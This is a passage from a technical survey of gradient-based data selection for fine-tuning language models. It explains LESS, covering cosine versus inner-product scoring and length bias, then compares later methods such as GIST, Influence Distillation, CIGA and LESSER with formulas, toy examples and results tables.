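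### Why inner products favour short answers

With the compressed vectors in hand, the influence of candidate $z$ on query $q$ is

$$\text{Inf}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\tilde\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\ \tilde\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where the tildes mark compressed vectors and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during epoch $i$. An average is necessary because the learning rate falls during training. With the rate at each individual step, a candidate could score highly merely because the run would have reached it early. The weights are far from equal. The rate follows a cosine curve after a brief initial rise, and if it reaches zero at the end of the run, the first checkpoint carries nearly half of the total weight and the last less than 3%.

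LESS uses the cosine where TracIn uses the inner product, and this change matters more than any other choice in the table. Data selected with inner products gave an average of 45.7, slightly below random selection. The low average is due to the length of the answers.

An example's loss is the average over the tokens of its answer, so its gradient is the average of the token gradients. Suppose each token gradient has a part of length 1 that all tokens in the answer share, perhaps because of their common topic, and a random part of length 10 that points in a new direction for each token. Averaging leaves the shared part alone, but the random parts increasingly cancel. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the length of the average is about

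$$\sqrt{1+\frac{100}{T}}$$

which is 10 for a single token, 3.3 for ten tokens and 1.4 for a hundred. Xia and colleagues offer a model of this kind as a partial explanation, with the caution that the tokens of a real text are related, so their random parts cannot be fully independent. In their data, gradients did shrink as answers grew longer, and so did the Adam updates. *LearnAlign* (2025) describes the same pattern in data selection for reinforcement learning.

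In this simple model, the random part raises an inner product as often as it lowers it, so short answers do not score higher on average. But their scores vary more, so they are overrepresented in the top 5%. A developer who selected that 5% would get many short examples whose gradients pointed the right way by chance.

In real data, short answers also tend to have a high loss, which lengthens their gradients further. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a study of fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety training, traces this to the token that marks the end of a response. A model trained mostly on long answers assigns a low probability to an end marker that comes early. In an answer of only a few tokens, the loss on that marker makes up much of the average loss.

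Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. Let candidate A from the toy example be a short answer and candidate C a long one:

| Candidate | Gradient | Length of gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short answer) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C (long answer) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Dividing by length puts C ahead of A, but the score then no longer estimates how far the query loss will fall, since a step on A would lower it more. Xia and colleagues accept this. They think selecting individual tokens would be a better remedy, because only some tokens in a response help the target, but computing a separate gradient for each token takes too much compute.

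The effect on the selected data was large. The table gives the average answer length in tokens; random samples average 105.

| Target | Length with inner product | Length with cosine | Score with inner product | Score with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11 | 15 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TyDiQA | 20 | 44 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 19 | 101 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

### The bias that remains

Even with cosine similarity, LESS selects much shorter answers than random sampling does for MMLU and TyDiQA. Some of this difference is appropriate. An MMLU answer is a single letter and a TyDiQA answer is a few words from a passage, so useful training examples may well be short too. For BBH, whose answers include written reasoning, the selected examples are almost as long as random ones.

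LESS also tends to select short examples when the target task needs longer answers. Nayak and colleagues compared subsets of 10,000 examples chosen with LESS gradients, with a model's hidden states and with text embeddings. The LESS subsets had the shortest examples on all five targets, including GSM8K and Codex, where a good answer takes several lines. The researchers suspect that longer examples help the other methods catch up as the budget grows.

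Results in mathematics suggest that this may hurt performance. In *TRIM*, Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used several methods to select data for GSM8K from the LESS pool. Their own method, also called TRIM, compares a model's internal representations token by token. The examples it chose averaged 446 tokens, while those LESS chose averaged 323. After training on 5% of the pool, Llama-2-7B scored 20.7 with the LESS selection and 29.5 with TRIM's, close to the 30.3 it reached with the whole pool. However, TRIM differs from LESS in much more than the length of the examples it selects, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of short examples.

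The model of shared and random parts predicts the reverse of the remaining bias, because the gradient of a short answer would consist mostly of its random part and have a low cosine with any query. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, suggest that averaging token gradients may distort the direction of the result as well as its length. Another possible cause is the Adam formula. As a candidate's own gradient shrinks, its update turns towards the running average $m$, which all candidates share. Long answers, which have smaller gradients, would then have similar updates and similar scores, and short answers would fill both ends of the ranking.

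Dai and colleagues computed LESS scores for seven target tasks at once and found that tasks whose query examples had shorter answers received higher average scores across the pool. The correlation between answer length and average score was −0.77 across six of the tasks. The seventh, a test of following precise instructions, did not fit the pattern. Six tasks are a small sample, and the correlation across individual query examples was only −0.08, so answer length can't be the main reason some queries receive higher scores than others. Differences between tasks still matter because of how LESS combines the scores.

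### From query scores to a training set

Many targets have natural subtasks, such as the subjects of MMLU or the languages of TyDiQA. LESS averages the compressed gradients within each subtask, compares every candidate with that average, and keeps the candidate's best result over all subtasks:

$$\text{score}(z)=\max_j\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\bar g_{j,i},\ \tilde\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),\qquad \bar g_{j,i}=\frac{1}{|Q_j|}\sum_{q\in Q_j}\tilde\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i)$$

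Here $Q_j$ is the set of query examples for subtask $j$. Taking the maximum lets a candidate qualify by helping with only one subtask. A candidate that scores 0.3 on Bengali questions and 0 on the other eight languages ranks above one that scores 0.2 on all nine. This is useful when few examples in the pool can help with every subject of a test like MMLU.

The formula has two side effects. First, the average within a subtask uses gradients at their original lengths, so a query with a long gradient counts for more than the others. Cosine similarity doesn't correct this because it is applied after the averaging. Second, the maximum doesn't balance the selection across subtasks. If all candidates tend to score higher on one subtask, examples chosen for that subtask can fill most of the training set. Dai and colleagues saw this happen when they treated their seven benchmarks as subtasks. MMLU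 had the highest average scores and the most selected examples, yet the model did no better on MMLU than with random data. Nayak and colleagues also found that the maximum rule did worse than other ways of using the same LESS scores.

LESS then takes the top 5% of the pool, though this cut-off is only a convention. When Xia and colleagues sorted the pool by similarity to a query set, they saw a small group with clearly higher values, then a sharp drop and a long, smooth decline. They left finding the best cut-off to later work. The final training again uses LoRA for four epochs. Because a small training set gives fewer steps per epoch, they also tried adding epochs to match the step count of larger sets, but this did not help.

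### Results against random data, all the data and no tuning

Xia and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for each model and benchmark, using a different random warm-up set each time. The table shows the average score and how far it is above or below the three baselines.

| Model | Benchmark | LESS 5% | Against random 5% | Against full pool | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
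| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 50.2 | +3.7 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 56.2 | +3.5 | +2.2 | +9.8 |
| | BBH | 41.5 | +2.6 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| | TyDiQA | 54.6 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| | BBH | 50.6 | +3.6 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 61.8 | +1.8 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 60.3 | +3.4 | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| | BBH | 56.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.1 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 2.5 points on average. Xia and colleagues describe the gain as 2 to 5 points, but it ranges from 0.6 to 3.7 when the same model selects and trains. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On MMLU with Llama-2-13B, the gain of 0.6 is less than the standard deviation of 0.7 across the three LESS runs. On TyDiQA with Mistral-7B, the standard deviation was 2.4.

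Mistral-7B did better with the selected 5% than with the full pool on every benchmark, whereas Llama-2-7B did so only on TyDiQA. The two stronger models scored higher on MMLU without fine-tuning, so LESS mainly reduced the loss there. Llama-2-13B lost 1.9 points with random data and 1.3 with selected data. Xia and colleagues suggest that a larger pool might help.

They also tried two other targets, with ten random query examples for each. On GSM8K, LESS scored 21.0, compared with 17.0 for random data and 14.0 without tuning, but training on the full pool did much better than training on the selected 5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LESS scored 48.0, compared with 41.0 for random data and 44.0 for the full pool.

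Nagaraj and colleagues reproduced the central result on the same pool and benchmarks. Llama-2-7B averaged 48.3 with LESS and 45.1 with random data, a gain of 3.1 points, compared with the 3.3 that Xia and colleagues found. Training on the full pool gave an average of 49.0, and LESS beat it only on TyDiQA, as in the original study.

A harder test gave a less favourable result. Dai and colleagues used LESS to choose a single training set for seven benchmarks, from a pool of mathematics, coding and logic problems called UltraInteract. With Llama-3-8B, a stronger model from 2024, the results were:

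| Share of pool | Random, average of seven | LESS, average of seven | Random, BBH | LESS, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

With a newer version of Mistral-7B, LESS beat random selection at all three budgets, but by less than a point. LESS was designed for one target at a time, and the maximum rule is a plausible cause of the small margin when the targets are so different. The pool also contributes, because nearly everything in UltraInteract is relevant to reasoning. A random sample from it is therefore a much stronger baseline than a random sample from a collection that mixes chat, translation and arithmetic.

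### What the selected examples look like

The best-known illustration of LESS uses a Bengali query from TyDiQA. The query pairs a passage on the history of Bengal under British rule with a question about when Bengal was divided (1905). LESS ranked an English example from the hand-written Dolly collection highest. That example pairs a short text on quantum computing with a question about the year researchers showed that a quantum computer was possible (1998). Methods that compare words or hidden states instead chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as filling in a missing word in a sentence about cricket or classifying hateful posts.

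Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that LESS finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning, whatever their language or topic. According to the Princeton blog post, the pattern also held for the top examples of other queries. But both answers in this pair are just a year, and the gradients come only from the answer's tokens, so a preference for answers of the same form would have produced the same match. One pair of examples isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

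The sources of the selected data fit either reading, because the examples resemble the target in both task and answer format. For MMLU, LESS selected mostly from FLAN V2, which contains many tasks with short, fixed answers. For TyDiQA it strongly favoured Dolly, where many questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and for BBH it favoured the chain-of-thought examples. Xia and colleagues found no simple relation between how much a method selected from a source and how well the trained model performed, so choosing the right source explains only part of the benefit.

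The bottom of the ranking is harder to interpret. For TyDiQA and BBH, some candidates had negative similarity to the query examples, so in theory training on them should raise the target loss. One of the lowest-scoring candidates for BBH was a common-sense question about where to find the nearest attic. Xia and colleagues looked through such examples and could not say what made them harmful. For MMLU, no candidate had a negative score. Taken literally, that would mean all 270,000 examples in the pool help with MMLU, including those that teach a model to write chat replies.

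## Gradient scores after LESS: better estimates and cheaper features

Like LESS, most later gradient methods compute a vector for every candidate and every query example, compare the two, and train on the closest matches. Some change how the comparison estimates a candidate's effect on the query loss. Others look for vectors that take less computation than the LESS features, which need a backward pass for every candidate at each of four checkpoints.

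### GIST: directions taken from the query gradients

LESS corrects for Adam by rescaling each parameter separately. Min, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, object that LoRA parameters don't act separately. LoRA's small matrices act through their product $BA$, so the effect of changing an entry of $A$ depends on $B$, and the loss tends to curve along combinations of parameters. Their two-parameter example has the Hessian

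$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10.5 & 9.5\\ 9.5 & 10.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature is 20 along the direction in which both parameters rise together, and 1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A correction that treats each parameter alone uses 10.5 for both, so it doesn't capture this difference.

GIST (Gradient Isometric Subspace Transformation) drops the Adam correction and proceeds as follows:

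1. Warm up the model for one epoch instead of four, and compute the plain gradient of every query example.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to these gradients. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the query gradients each one accounts for. Keep the first $r$ as the columns of a matrix $V_r$.
3. Describe each candidate's gradient by its $r$ coordinates along those directions, and score the candidate by its best cosine similarity with any query example:

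$$\text{score}(z)=\max_j\ \cos\!\big(V_r^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\ V_r^{\top}\nabla\ell(q_j;\theta)\big)$$

For MMLU, 150 directions account for 95% of the variation among the 285 query gradients, so Min and colleagues keep 150. They keep 50 for BBH and all nine for TyDiQA.

When all nine directions are kept, the query gradient lies entirely within them, so the projection doesn't change its inner product with a candidate gradient. The projection changes only the candidate's length, so the cosine now divides by the length of the part of the candidate that lies within those directions. Suppose a toy model has three parameters and two query examples with gradients (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0).

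| Candidate | Gradient | Best ordinary cosine | Best GIST cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 2, 10) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| E | (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Most of D's gradient is in the third parameter, which has no first-order effect on either query. This lowers D's score under ordinary cosine similarity but not under GIST. Ignoring that part of the gradient makes sense if such parts cancel out across a batch. However, a candidate with almost nothing in common with the queries can still score highly if the small remaining part of its gradient happens to align with theirs, which is much more likely in nine dimensions than in millions.

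Min and colleagues tested GIST on the same pool and benchmarks as the original LESS experiments, with one old model and two newer ones. The table shows scores averaged over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | GIST 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.4 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.5 | 53.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 55.4 |

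GIST had the higher score in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but several of these margins are within the variation between runs. On MMLU with Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the longest examples (57.6) beat both GIST (56.1) and LESS (56.5).

The ablations cast doubt on curvature as the reason for the gain. When GIST used four checkpoints, as LESS does, its average on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 57.8 to 56.8, only 0.2 above LESS. Most of its lead on that model therefore seems to come from using the first checkpoint alone. On TyDiQA, the score was 69.2 with data selected at the first epoch and 64.3 with data selected at the fourth. Min and colleagues suggest that the query gradients become less varied as training continues, so later checkpoints carry less information. But Xia and colleagues had found that LESS did worse with one checkpoint than with four.

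Min and colleagues also expected a smaller LoRA rank to increase the coupling between parameters and so hurt LESS more than the other method. But when they reduced the rank from 128 to 8, both methods' averages fell by 0.7 points.

The algorithm also departs from the theory. The theory starts from the inverse Hessian, which gives the most weight to directions of low curvature, but GIST keeps the directions of high curvature and does not weight them. When Min and colleagues selected by the last direction alone, where the theory predicts the largest possible gains, the BBH score fell from 48.0 to 38.5, which they attribute to noise. Developers also train with Adam, so training on a candidate would produce Adam's step, even if a step that allowed for coupling would be better.

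GIST still needs a warm-up. Without one, it averaged 54.6 on Llama-3.2-3B, close to the 54.1 for randomly selected data. With a warm-up, Min and colleagues needed 13.5 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 54 hours for LESS, because they used one checkpoint instead of four.

Storage fell more sharply, from 75 gigabytes to 217 megabytes for three tasks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because GIST keeps at most 150 numbers per candidate. Those numbers are coordinates along one target's directions, so GIST must compute the candidate gradients again for each later target, which takes 12 hours, whereas LESS can reuse its stored vectors. If targets arrive one at a time, GIST takes more total time than LESS from the fifth target onwards.

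### Influence Distillation: interactions between candidates

GIST, like LESS, scores candidates one by one. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, begin with the whole pool and ask how much weight each of its $n$ examples should get in a single training step. They expand the query loss to second order, which includes the curvature that the one-step formula leaves out. The best weights $w$ then minimise

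$$f(w)=-p^{\top}w+\frac{\eta}{2}\,w^{\top}Qw,\qquad p_i=g_i\cdot g_T,\qquad Q_{ik}=\frac{1}{n}\,g_i^{\top}H_T\,g_k$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of candidate $i$, and $g_T$ and $H_T$ are the gradient and Hessian of the average query loss. The vector $p$ contains the familiar one-step scores. The matrix $Q$ describes how pairs of candidates interact. If two candidates push the model the same way along a curved direction, $Q_{ik}$ is positive and the pair is worth less than the sum of its scores. In principle, this would fix the problem of duplicates.

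The exact solution, $w=Q^{-1}p/\eta$, was useless in practice. In a small regression experiment, some weights were negative or extremely large, and the solution stopped being valid after one step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to $n$, and add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to spread the weight more evenly across examples.

They then drop $Q$ as well. It is multiplied by the learning rate, which is only 0.00002 in their fine-tuning runs, and they found its effect negligible. What remains has a simple solution:

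$$w_i=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{p_i-\tau}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to $n$. Nikdan and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ until the number of candidates with positive weight equals the budget, then ignore the weights during training. This selects the candidates with the highest $p_i$, as an ordinary ranking would. They also normalise the gradients, as LESS does. With several query examples, they use round-robin selection, choosing the best remaining candidate for each query in turn.

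So the method's main experiments use no second-order information, although the paper presents it as a central feature. The argument for dropping $Q$ also holds only within one tiny step, where two duplicates barely interact. Over a whole run, the model may learn from the first copy nearly everything it could learn from the second.

The part of Influence Distillation that survives in practice is a way to avoid computing most of the gradients:

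1. Choose 4,096 examples at random from a pool of 200,000. These are the landmarks, and only they get a full gradient and a true score.
2. Compute a cheaper vector for every example in the pool. It records how the output of the model's first four blocks would change if their parameters moved in a random direction, averaged over two such directions. This takes no backward pass.
3. Express each example's cheap vector as a combination of the landmarks' cheap vectors, and combine the landmarks' scores in the same proportions.

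If a candidate's easily computed vector is 0.7 times that of one landmark plus 0.3 times that of another, and the landmarks' scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the candidate's estimated score is 0.31. The method assumes that the gradients combine in the same proportions as these vectors. Nikdan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not recover the gradients accurately. They prove that the resulting weights can still be close to the right ones if the errors average out to zero, but the regression they use to find the proportions does not guarantee that the errors will do so.

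They compared the method with Ivison and colleagues' RDS+, which selects examples by the similarity of a model's hidden states, giving more weight to later tokens. The table shows average gains over random selection on six tasks, with 10,000 examples selected.

| Model | Influence Distillation | RDS+ | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.30 | +1.85 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.77 | +1.65 | +0.98 |
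| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.52 | +4.28 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.18 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

The large gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes almost entirely from SQuAD, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13. The average gain on the other five tasks was 0.2 points. These results also do not include an untuned baseline.

Nikdan and colleagues estimate that their selection takes 2.9 to 3.5 times less computation than RDS+. The estimate leaves out a warm-up on 10,000 random examples, which RDS+ doesn't need. Counting one pass of that warm-up in the same way would reduce the advantage on Llama-2-7B from 3.2 times to about 2.2. They argue that the warm-up matters less as the pool grows and that a shorter one would be enough.

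They also checked why a warm-up helps by saving Llama-2-7B every ten steps while training it on random data, then comparing the gradients of unseen examples between consecutive checkpoints. The gradient directions changed a lot in the first steps and then quickly settled, as Xia and colleagues had suspected.

### Rewording the query set

A query example's gradient depends on its wording and layout as well as its content. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of each query set that differed only in minor wording or formatting. They ran LESS on each version and compared the selections using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

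On Llama-2-7B, the average similarity between selections was 48%, so two selections shared about 65% of their examples. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Base, the average similarity was only 13%, or about 23% shared. Two random selections of 5% of the data would share 5% of their examples. A developer who rephrases the instruction before eight arithmetic problems may therefore get a largely different training set.

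Gu and colleagues' own method, CIGA, computes gradients in just one layer of the model. To choose the layer, it compares the Adam updates that the reworded queries would cause:

$$S_l=\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

Here $\hat\mu_l$ is the average length of the updates in layer $l$ and $\hat\sigma_l$ is how much they vary between versions of the same query, both standardised across layers. The highest-scoring layer was always near the middle, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B-Base. Gu and colleagues suggest that early layers deal more with words and syntax, and late layers more with the form of the output.

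CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by text similarity. If $R_{\text{grad}}$ and $R_{\text{sem}}$ are a candidate's positions in the two lists, its final score is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{r+R_{\text{grad}}}+\frac{\beta}{r+R_{\text{sem}}}$$

where $r$ is a smoothing constant. CIGA sets $\beta$ separately for each task. Text similarity gets more weight when rewording changes the gradients a lot compared with the differences between query examples. It gets less weight when the best text matches are already very close, since relying on them would make the selection too narrow.

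The table gives the average similarity between selections and the average score on five benchmarks after training on 5% of the pool.

| Model | Method | Similarity between selections | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Random | | 45.7 |
| | LESS | 48% | 46.4 |
| | CIGA, gradients only | 56% | 47.2 |
| | CIGA | 58% | 47.8 |
| | Full pool | | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Random | | 72.4 |
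| | LESS | 40% | 73.0 |
| | CIGA, gradients only | 47% | 73.3 |
| | CIGA | 49% | 73.4 |
| | Full pool | | 71.2 |

Stability alone proves little, because a method that ignored the query set would reach 100%. CIGA was less stable than LESS on TyDiQA with Qwen3-4B-Base (50% against 63%). The case for CIGA depends on its scores, which are only slightly better than those of LESS, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the difference was not statistically significant. Gu and colleagues also chose the method's settings on TyDiQA, one of the benchmarks in the average, and report no untuned baseline.

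The GSM8K results are more informative because the pool included examples from GSM8K itself, so a good method had clearly relevant examples to select. On Llama-2-7B, LESS scored 17.6, barely above random selection (17.3), while simple text similarity scored 21.9 and CIGA 19.6.

CIGA took 21.4 hours on an A100, compared with 74.1 for LESS, mostly because it computed gradients at one checkpoint instead of four. Restricting the gradient to one layer doesn't explain the difference, since CIGA spent 20 hours computing gradients at its single checkpoint, while LESS spent 70 hours at four, or 17.5 hours for each.

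### Gradients without a target

GradFiltering, from *Uncertainty-aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), uses gradients for a different purpose. According to Gu and colleagues, it tracks a candidate's gradients during fine-tuning, taking their decay as a sign of how much there is to learn from the example and their variance as a measure of uncertainty.

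This score doesn't use any query examples, so a candidate's rank is the same whether the developer wants to improve the model's Python or its Bengali. That is fine for building a smaller general-purpose dataset, but for a single target it omits the comparison with query examples that LESS depends on. In the earlier toy example, candidate B had the longest gradient but was useless for the query, and it was impossible to tell this from B's gradient alone.

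### LESSER: the gradient of the output layer

Computing a full gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the text through the model to get its predictions, and a backward pass, which traces the loss back through every layer. Zhang and colleagues avoid the backward pass by using only the gradient of the last layer, which they can calculate directly from the results of the forward pass.

At each position, the model has summarised the text so far in a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $i$ a raw score $a_i=\sum_j W_{ij}h_j$, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

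$$p_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_v e^{a_v}}$$

If the correct token is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y=-a_y+\log\sum_v e^{a_v}$. Its derivative with respect to each raw score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}=p_i-e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. This is the prediction error: the probability that the model gave minus the probability it should have given. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $a_i$, at a rate of $h_j$, so by the chain rule

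$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}=(p_i-e_i)\,h_j$$

The gradient for one token is therefore the prediction error times the hidden state. For a whole response, the method adds these products up:

$$g=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the hidden state is (1, 2), and the correct word is "no".

| Word | Probability | Prediction error | Gradient of its row in $W$ |
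|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| no | 0.3 | −0.7 | (−0.7, −1.4) |
| maybe | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |

A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the row for "no" by (0.07, 0.14), which raises that word's score by 0.07 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 = 0.35. The scores of "yes" and "maybe" fall by 0.25 and 0.10. The probability of "no" rises from 0.30 to 0.43.

The formula also makes clear how these features differ from hidden states. For two tokens with errors $r$ and $r'$ and hidden states $h$ and $h'$, the inner product of the gradients is

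$$(r\cdot r')\,(h\cdot h')$$

A candidate token matches a query token only if both their hidden states and their errors are similar. Suppose a second example has the same hidden state and predictions, but the correct word is "yes", so its error is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Hidden-state similarity would treat the two examples as identical, but their gradient inner product is −0.42 × 5 = −2.1, so training on one should worsen the model's prediction on the other.

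For Llama-2-7B, the output-layer gradient has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, about as many as the LoRA gradient in LESS. Zhang and colleagues avoid building it by using random projections to compress each prediction error to 64 numbers and each hidden state to 128, then multiplying the two compressed vectors. The result has 64 × 128 = 8,192 entries, the same number as the projected gradient in LESS.

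### LESSER and LESS compared

Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from their pool of about 197,000, using round-robin selection for every method. They then fine-tuned all the weights of four models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo3-7B. The targets were the five tasks usually used with this pool. Over the 60 combinations of model, task and budget, the mean absolute difference in score was 1.3 points between LESSER and LESS, and 2.6 points between LESSER and random selection.

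Averages over the 20 combinations of model and task show the direction of the difference:

| Budget | LESSER | LESS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 51.0 |
| 10,000 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 53.6 |

LESS had a small lead over LESSER at the two larger budgets. It beat LESSER on TyDiQA by 3.1 and 4.4 points with the two Llama models at 1,000 examples, but LESSER did better on Codex with Llama-2-7B at every budget.

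Most of LESSER's 2.9-point advantage over random selection at 5,000 examples comes from one case, OLMo3-7B on GSM8K. There, random data averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 12.1, while both gradient methods scored above 70. Without that case, the advantage is 0.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, the methods were within 1.3 points of each other for every model at the two larger budgets.

On an A100, Zhang and colleagues processed the same 10,000 candidates in 576 seconds with LESSER and 2,563 seconds with one checkpoint of LESS. Scaled up to the whole pool, these times become 3.16 hours for LESSER and 56.16 hours for LESS with four checkpoints, a factor of 17.8. The number of checkpoints accounts for a factor of 4, and LESSER's faster feature computation accounts for the remaining 4.4. LESSER also needs no warm-up.

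The two pipelines differ in several other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output-layer gradient. LESSER takes plain gradients from the pretrained model, without the LoRA parameters, Adam correction or warm-up checkpoints that LESS uses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. Without a warm-up, LESS and GIST both did little better than random selection, but LESSER does well. This may be because output-layer gradients are useful from the start, or because of the newer pool, the round-robin rule or the full fine-tuning. Testing both features at the same checkpoint would help to settle the question.

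### Different examples, similar updates

LESSER and LESS reach similar scores with almost entirely different data. On Llama-2-7B with a budget of 5,000 examples, their selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.037 and shared between 214 and 505 examples, depending on the task. This overlap is small, but larger than the roughly 127 examples that two random selections of that size would share.

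Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the updates that the two sets cause. They drew batches of 128 examples from each set and computed each batch's full gradient at the pretrained model. Even two random batches have gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.81, because much of the gradient at the start of training is common to the whole pool. Comparing the gradients directly would therefore be misleading, so they first subtracted the average gradient of a random batch.

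| Batches compared with LESS batches | Centred alignment (median) |
|---|---|
| Other batches from the same LESS selection | 0.53 |
| LESSER | 0.29 |
| RDS+ | 0.03 |
| Random | about 0 |

LESSER batches update the model in a direction partly shared with LESS batches. Their alignment with LESS batches was more than half as strong as the alignment among LESS batches, and it was positive in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

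The earlier model of shared and random parts, applied to whole examples instead of tokens, explains how different examples can do this. If the shared part has length 1 and points towards the target, and the random part has length 10, two useful examples have a cosine of only about 0.01, so a ranking of individual examples will be very noisy. But two batches of 128 with no examples in common have a cosine of 0.56, so a pool of 197,000 may contain many interchangeable sets.

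The timing of the improvement supports this account. In 80-step training runs, the models trained on LESSER and LESS data achieved 84% and 82% of their largest reduction in query loss by step 10, compared with 35% for random data. Alignment measured at the pretrained model therefore describes the early stage of training, when selection has most of its effect.

However, a method can score well on benchmarks without aligning with LESS. RDS+ batches have almost no alignment with LESS, but RDS+ averaged 54.3 at the same budget, slightly more than LESSER or LESS. The alignment results explain why LESSER behaves like LESS, but they don't show whether LESS's direction is the best one.

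### Keeping a few components or compressing everything

LESS compresses the gradient of all the LoRA parameters with a random projection. LESSER and CIGA keep only the gradient of one component of the model, and they compress that too.

Random projection is a safer way to reproduce the full-gradient ranking than using only the late layers. Zhang and colleagues tested partial gradients by starting with the output layer and adding the model's blocks one at a time, from last to first. The median correlation with the full-gradient ranking was 0.52 for the output layer alone, 0.65 with half of the blocks, and 1.00 with all of them. The information behind the ranking is spread through the whole network, so a small set of late layers can't reproduce it.

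But a developer may not need an accurate copy of the full ranking. Gu and colleagues got slightly better scores from one middle layer at one checkpoint than from all layers at four checkpoints. Combining three or five layers improved the average by at most 0.2 points. In 19 of 20 cases in the LESSER experiments, the top tenth of candidates by output-layer score also tended to score well on the rest of the network. Gradients from one part of the network can therefore miss much of the detailed ordering and still give high scores to candidates that the full gradient would score highly.

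A random projection reduces storage but adds computation, because it is applied after the gradient has been computed. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 15% of the computation for LESS features to the projection itself. Keeping only one component's gradient saves a lot of time only if it avoids the backward pass, as it does for the output layer. A middle layer still needs a backward pass through all the layers above it.

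## From scores to a training set

LESS and its successors produce a grid of scores, with one row for each candidate and one column for each query example. The developer still needs a rule that turns this grid into a training set, and different rules choose different data from the same scores. Suppose there are three candidates, two query examples and a budget of two:

| Candidate | Score for query 1 | Score for query 2 | Maximum | Sum |
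|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Ranking by the maximum or by the sum selects a and b, which both help mainly with query 1. Round-robin selection picks the best candidate for query 1, a, and then the best remaining candidate for query 2, c.

### Maximum and round-robin

The maximum rule, which LESS uses, ranks candidates by their highest score on any query example or subtask. This assumes that scores are comparable across queries, but nearly all candidates may score higher on some queries than on others. When Dai and colleagues averaged the LESS scores for each query over their pool, the averages within a single benchmark differed by more than 0.0025, although the highest average for any query was only 0.001. Such offsets can change the selection. For example, adding 0.5 to every score for query 2 leaves that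 query's ranking unchanged, but the maximum rule would then select c and a instead of a and b.

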